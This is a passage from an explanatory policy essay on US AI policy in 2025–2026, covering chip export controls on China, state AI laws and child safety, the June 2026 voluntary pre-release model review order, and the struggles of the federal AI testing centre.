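Nvidia has since stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17, without giving a reason. She said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the three months to October 25. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Nvidia has left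 such sales out of its forecast for the current quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

### Do sales keep China dependent?

The best case for selling chips to China starts with the effect on Huawei, which loses a sale, and with it money for research, when a Chinese company buys from Nvidia. Krishnan told Axios that American exports slow Huawei's technical progress in this way, and Sacks made the same point about market share. Exports also help pay for Nvidia's research, and Chinese engineers who keep writing software for American chips will find it harder to switch. If the chips are a generation old, the United States gives up less than it would by selling its best ones. If China is going to build good chips eventually regardless of US policy, American companies can at least earn money from sales until then.

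Estevez calls the dependence argument "specious". He says that since its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015, China has had a playbook of learning the technology, undercutting the market and then owning it. Buchanan and Pottinger see the same pattern in solar panels, electric vehicles and telecommunications. They note that reports of another $70 billion for Chinese chip production appeared within days of the H200 decision. They also cite a party-controlled newspaper, which wrote that companies would use Nvidia's chips only until domestic ones were ready.

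Estevez also disputes what counts as market share. If a Chinese model runs on American chips, he says, "it's a Chinese stack at that point." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued at the same Axios event that selling chips to China defeats the purpose, because the chips improve Chinese models that compete with American ones around the world. Amodei has an interest here, since Anthropic makes some of those American models, but his point follows from Krishnan's own definition, which counts chips, models and applications. A sale to the Emirates can win all three for American companies, while a sale to Alibaba wins only the chips and helps a rival in models and applications.

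Beijing's actions in 2026 support part of each side's argument. The Chinese government restricted H200 purchases even though its companies wanted the chips, apparently to reduce their dependence on American technology. That suggests it believes, as Krishnan does, that American chips take business from Chinese ones. But it also shows that China can end its dependence when it chooses, so the United States cannot rely on that dependence. The restrictions also left China with far fewer H200s than Buchanan and Pottinger had reason to fear in December 2025. Their warning about the chips' military value is untested, and would matter more if Beijing released the 600,000 in Hong Kong.

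The lost-revenue argument is weaker than it sounds. Estevez answered it in The Wire China by quoting a slogan from his former boss, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, "Democracy is good for business." He gave a better answer in January, when he said companies could sell to data centres in many other countries. The Trump administration has also undercut its own case by taking a share of the proceeds from chip sales. As Axios pointed out, that money would otherwise have gone to the American companies whose growth the sales are supposed to support.

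### Enforcement and time

Estevez admits that export controls eventually stop being useful. "The controls are good until the Chinese can produce something as good," he said, and after that there is no point in having them. He and Raimondo both believed their time was limited, and they hoped to keep as big a lead as possible but didn't expect a huge one. He thinks China is still well behind in advanced chips and further behind in the machines that make them.

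DeepSeek's case shows how hard it is to judge China's progress on chips. Buchanan and Pottinger wrote that DeepSeek had reportedly tried and failed to train a new system on Chinese chips in 2025. In April 2026 Huawei said its chips could run DeepSeek's latest model, though some reports suggested DeepSeek had trained it on restricted Nvidia chips. Estevez thinks Huawei's chips are more useful for inference than for training. If he is right, the controls still make training harder but do less to limit how widely China can use the models it has.

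He is less convincing when he denies that the controls pushed China to develop its own chips faster. Made in China 2025 predates Biden's controls by seven years, so the controls did not create the ambition, but they could still have added urgency and guaranteed Huawei customers who had no other supplier.

Estevez concedes that BIS's 175 or so agents, who cover the whole world, are too few to stop people smuggling chips made outside the United States. He calls its two enforcement officers in mainland China and one in Hong Kong "certainly not enough", though he would rather catch the chips before they get that far. He believes smugglers cannot move the volumes China needs. Buchanan and Pottinger acknowledge reports that DeepSeek evades the controls, which weakens Buchanan's use of the company as proof that the controls work. Lax enforcement is as much a reason to hire more agents as to abandon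 the controls, but it means the Biden team achieved less than its written rules suggest.

Estevez still considers export controls a national security tool, as he insisted in 2024, but he accepts part of the logic behind Trump's deal-making. He said that trading chip controls for a larger agreement would be like arms control, where governments also bargain with things they consider vital. When he left office, he said he hoped his successor would be a "paranoid schizophrenic". Asked in 2026 whether this had happened, he said no, but he declined to criticise the people now in the job and said they would follow the president, whom he called "a transactional guy".

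### Where the parties agree

Trump's critics on chips include many Republicans. Pottinger worked on the first restrictions. Estevez describes a "continuity of action" from Trump's first term to Biden's, beginning with the effort to stop the Dutch company ASML selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP, chaired by Republican John Moolenaar, warned that China would use the H200 for its military and for surveillance. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the new limits on remote access and said that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

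Agreement is widest on chipmaking equipment. Buchanan approves of the AI Action Plan's proposals to tighten controls on it, and he and Estevez both say the existing controls keep Huawei from producing good chips in large numbers. The remaining disagreement, among people who want strict controls, is about method. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would apply American law to foreign-made chipmaking equipment if its production involved American technology. Estevez is "not a big fan" of the bill. He spent much of his time at BIS persuading Japan and the Netherlands to adopt their own restrictions, and he thinks a blanket rule would take away Washington's room to negotiate. He admits that some allies preferred to be compelled by the United States, because they could then blame Washington for lost sales.

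## What do Biden officials object to in Trump's domestic policy, and did the 2026 model reviews answer them?

Estevez has focused on chips, and Buchanan mostly has too. Prabhakar makes the fullest case against the Trump administration's domestic AI policy. She argues that the federal government has stopped doing work that nobody else will do, both in protecting people from AI and in making it useful to them. She spends little time defending Biden's executive order.

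### Prabhakar's case

*America Needs Better AI Ambitions* (Prabhakar and Ramzanali, 2025) appeared on December 11, 2025, the day Trump signed his order against state AI laws. Asad Ramzanali had been Prabhakar's chief of staff at OSTP. They begin with harms they say are already happening: suicides that chatbots encouraged, fake sexual images of real people, surveillance of workers and new kinds of fraud. They write that these are "not hypothetical distractions". None of these harms is existential, although Kratsios had accused Biden's officials of an obsession with the end of humanity. The essay does also warn that AI tools for biology could help a terrorist.

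Their second argument is that companies will not deliver the promised benefits on their own. Drugs are the best example. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves about fifty new ones a year. AI can suggest promising molecules, but each must still pass clinical trials. A model that predicted safety and effectiveness well enough to speed up approval would need data from many past trials, including the failures. Pharmaceutical companies own that data and are reluctant to share it. Prabhakar and Ramzanali want the government to create ways to share the data, pay for the research and test the resulting models to the FDA's standards.

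This is a stronger argument than a general call for public spending, because it identifies a job that no single company has much reason to do. The history of AlphaFold, the model that predicts the shapes of proteins, offers some support to both sides. Google's DeepMind built it, but trained it on data that scientists had gathered over decades with government support. The essay's claim that AI has so far mostly automated emails and summarised meetings is less convincing, since it was incomplete in 2025 and is even less accurate now.

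The third argument concerns cuts to federal agencies. According to the essay, the health department had lost 20,000 employees, the Department of Education half its staff, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the weather service, as many as 1,300 people. An AI model can produce a 24-hour forecast in a second or two, where older methods can take an hour or more, but it cannot use weather balloon readings if nobody launches the balloons. The staff figures cover whole agencies, so they don't show how much AI-related work has stopped. At a Harvard Kennedy School forum, Prabhakar described the wider pattern as "an assault on the public investment in research". Buchanan worries about the loss of skilled civil servants. He has a personal stake, since recruiting AI specialists was part of the Biden team's record.

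Kratsios gave a partial reply when he testified to a House subcommittee on January 14, 2026. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), he promoted the Genesis Mission, a programme that combines federal data with government supercomputers so that AI can help design experiments and make predictions in medicine, energy and farming. He called it the largest federal scientific effort since Apollo. Its aims are close to Prabhakar's, so it is hard to say that the administration has no public ambitions for AI. But the programme uses federal data and doesn't release the trial data that drug companies hold. At the same hearing, the Democrat Haley Stevens said that the 2026 budget cut $325 million from NIST and 500 jobs from its laboratories.

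### State laws and children

Prabhakar's sharpest criticism is about children. In *'Huge red flag'*, a November 2025 interview with Fast Company, she said the federal government had not taken "even the minimal actions" to protect them, despite bipartisan support. She thought it made no sense to tell states to leave AI to Washington and then oppose every action there.

Trump officials answer that state laws are a burden in themselves. Sacks has cited some 1,200 of them, a figure that must include pending or dropped bills, because states had enacted far fewer. Kratsios told the House again that a "tremendous patchwork" of laws suits "deep-pocketed" technology companies best. He allowed for sector-specific rules but objects to general rules for AI, especially when fifty states write them separately.

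The patchwork argument is reasonable for laws that apply to every business using AI, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It is weaker for laws on the most advanced models. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the main threshold in Biden's order, and few start-ups train models that large.

The administration can point to the exemption for child safety laws in Trump's December order, but in the Federal Register text it applies only to the bill his advisers were to draft for Congress. The sections on suing states and withholding broadband money contain no such exemption, so the administration could use either against a child safety law it judged onerous enough. However, the order also says that a national framework should protect children.

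Resistance to the order came from both parties. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the full committee, told Kratsios that 36 state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against hasty preemption. She also quoted Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, as saying an executive order cannot preempt state legislation. But she did not defend every state measure, noting that her own state's governor had vetoed one that went too far.

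By June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against the Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Members of both parties had also circulated a draft bill that would set federal rules and temporarily override some state ones. The bill would meet Prabhakar's objection better than the December order did, because it would replace the state laws it overrode with federal rules.

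### The June 2026 order

The Trump administration began to examine new models more closely in the spring of 2026. On May 5 it announced agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, would examine the models under agreements much like those it had made with OpenAI and Anthropic under Biden.

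An executive order took longer. A draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, said Trump rejected that draft, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the government would ask for only a month under the final version.

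Trump signed it on June 2 as Executive Order 14409. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by crediting him with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden years. It then sets up a process that works as follows:

- Government agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks.
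- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials, Kratsios among them.
- A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that, for example, they can find and repair weaknesses in important systems before attackers do.

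Sacks insists that this is not an "FDA for AI", a body that must approve each model before a company can sell it. The June order supports him, stating that nothing in its section on models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An AI company could ignore the order without breaking the law, unlike a drug company that ignored the FDA. But the administration's actions outside the order cast doubt on Sacks's description.

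### Anthropic, OpenAI and the complaints from industry

By late June the administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at leading AI companies told Politico they considered this improvised approach more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. Some of the industry's money had helped elect Trump on the promise that he would leave AI alone. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) also found some in the industry "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation".

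These executives' complaint deserves more weight than the usual lobbying because they were asking for formal rules. Kratsios himself had told the House in January that American innovators "will need regulatory clarity and certainty". Even so, companies often complain about whatever rule they currently face, and Biden's requirements can look better now that nobody has to meet them. "Anything Biden had proposed" is also a broad comparison, since his diffusion rule would have restricted exports of the most advanced closed models.

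Some critics also suspected favouritism. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, a libertarian who generally opposes AI regulation, said the administration's priorities seemed to have shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". He worried about what would happen to companies out of political favour.

Ball had made a similar criticism months earlier, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The law behind the label concerns suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Ball has argued that the Pentagon was free to walk away from a contract it disliked, but not to punish the company for insisting on those terms.

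Ball's objection matters because he was the AI Action Plan's main staff author and cannot easily be accused of wanting Biden's policies back. But it only partly supports Prabhakar. She wants the government to do more about AI, while he wants it to stop using its power against a company without clear legal grounds. Their views are closest on government misuse of AI. The headline of her Fast Company interview describes her as warning about AI and "the authoritarian moment", and the contract terms Anthropic defended would have limited one such use.

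### How the reviews compare with Biden's order

The June order and the reporting duties in Biden's order are both meant to help the government learn what powerful models can do, but they call for different things.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Trigger | Computing power used in training | NSA director's decision, based on a classified test of cyber ability |
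| What the developer provides | Reports on training plans, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
| Timing | Regular reports, including on planned training | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Can a developer tell in advance whether the duty or request applies? | Yes, from the size of the training run | Only by asking the government |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

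Biden's order was formally stricter because companies had to comply, but it required them to hand over documents. Under the June order, the government asks for the model itself, so a company that cooperates with Trump's reviews may give up more than it did under Biden's reporting rules. The closest precedent for the reviews is the voluntary testing at Biden's AI Safety Institute.

Trump's trigger is better in one respect, because it rests on a direct test of what a model can do, which addresses Kratsios's complaint about arbitrary computing thresholds. There is also a security reason to keep the test secret. But the trigger is less predictable, because a company has to ask officials who apply a standard it may not be allowed to see.

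The 2026 reviews are also closer to Biden's mandatory reporting than their voluntary status suggests, because a company that has watched the government restrict Anthropic's exports may not feel free to refuse one. Nobody has shown that the administration used those restrictions to make companies cooperate, and it may have imposed them for other reasons. But Biden's rules specified what companies had to report, while companies under the 2026 arrangements have to guess how the government would respond to a refusal.

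The reviews have continued. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the Commerce Department managed them and had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had encouraged the reviews behind the scenes. Wiles has since left the job. She had been the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. Because the reviews rest on voluntary agreements and a few senior supporters, they can change quickly when one of those supporters leaves.

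### What the reviews leave out

Buchanan, Prabhakar and Krishnan do not appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 reviews. With the reviews, the Trump administration has conceded one of the main points that the two Biden officials, Buchanan and Prabhakar, had made earlier, that the government needs to examine advanced models before release. The reviews do very little about Prabhakar's other objections. A test of cyber ability does not make drug companies share data, limit the government's own use of AI, or show whether a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to commit suicide.

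The June order partly addresses Buchanan's worry about staff. It expands a federal hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists and sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate on fixing software flaws. But these specialists work in one field, and Prabhakar is also concerned about the people who run clinical research, schools policy and weather forecasting.

For other risks, the administration also preferred cooperation to new rules. On September 29, Trump signed an order called *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) and announced an accord with AI companies. Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump also had the executive branch replace the term "artificial intelligence"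 with "super intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported.

Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and previously worked at Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's old firm, defended this approach to Curi. He said the worst mistake would be to write rules that assume knowledge about AI won't change. He and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards can restrain companies about as well as government oversight, because of the consequences under securities law. Kupor's warning is fair when applied to statutes, but Biden's order had let the Commerce Department update its thresholds. Audits and board reports may work for risks that threaten a company's value, but securities law protects investors, and a product can harm children without costing shareholders much.

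### The task force and the testing centre

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4 to bring the government's AI work together. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Curi also calls Kupor a co-chair. Clayton had just become Trump's "AI czar", the informal title Sacks once held. Sacks, Vance and Bessent are also members.

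The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Its members disagree. According to Curi, Bessent is among those who favour some oversight, while Sacks is among those who fear that regulation would slow development and reduce competition. Kupor suggested that the group might divide AI regulation among existing agencies, but said it was too early to know.

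The centre that tests models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has struggled. This is its third name in three years. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation. The head of NIST has been filling in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November 8. It has also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

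This is the best evidence for Prabhakar's argument about government capacity, and it concerns the agency that the reviews depend on. The centre's small budgets began under Biden, but without a permanent leader it is badly placed to test the products of companies that spend many billions. Because its results are not public, people also have to take the reviews on trust. OpenAI, whose models the centre examines, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

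The White House has become more involved in the centre's work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it in about April, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

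Kratsios, who once complained that Biden's officials had made NIST a tester of model safety, now helps run its model evaluations. His involvement might bring the centre money and attention, but critics fear it will also let politics or the industry's wishes influence the testers' findings. The White House did not specifically answer questions about the centre, but said Trump had commissioned a report on AI's risks from the advisory council that Sacks and Kratsios lead.
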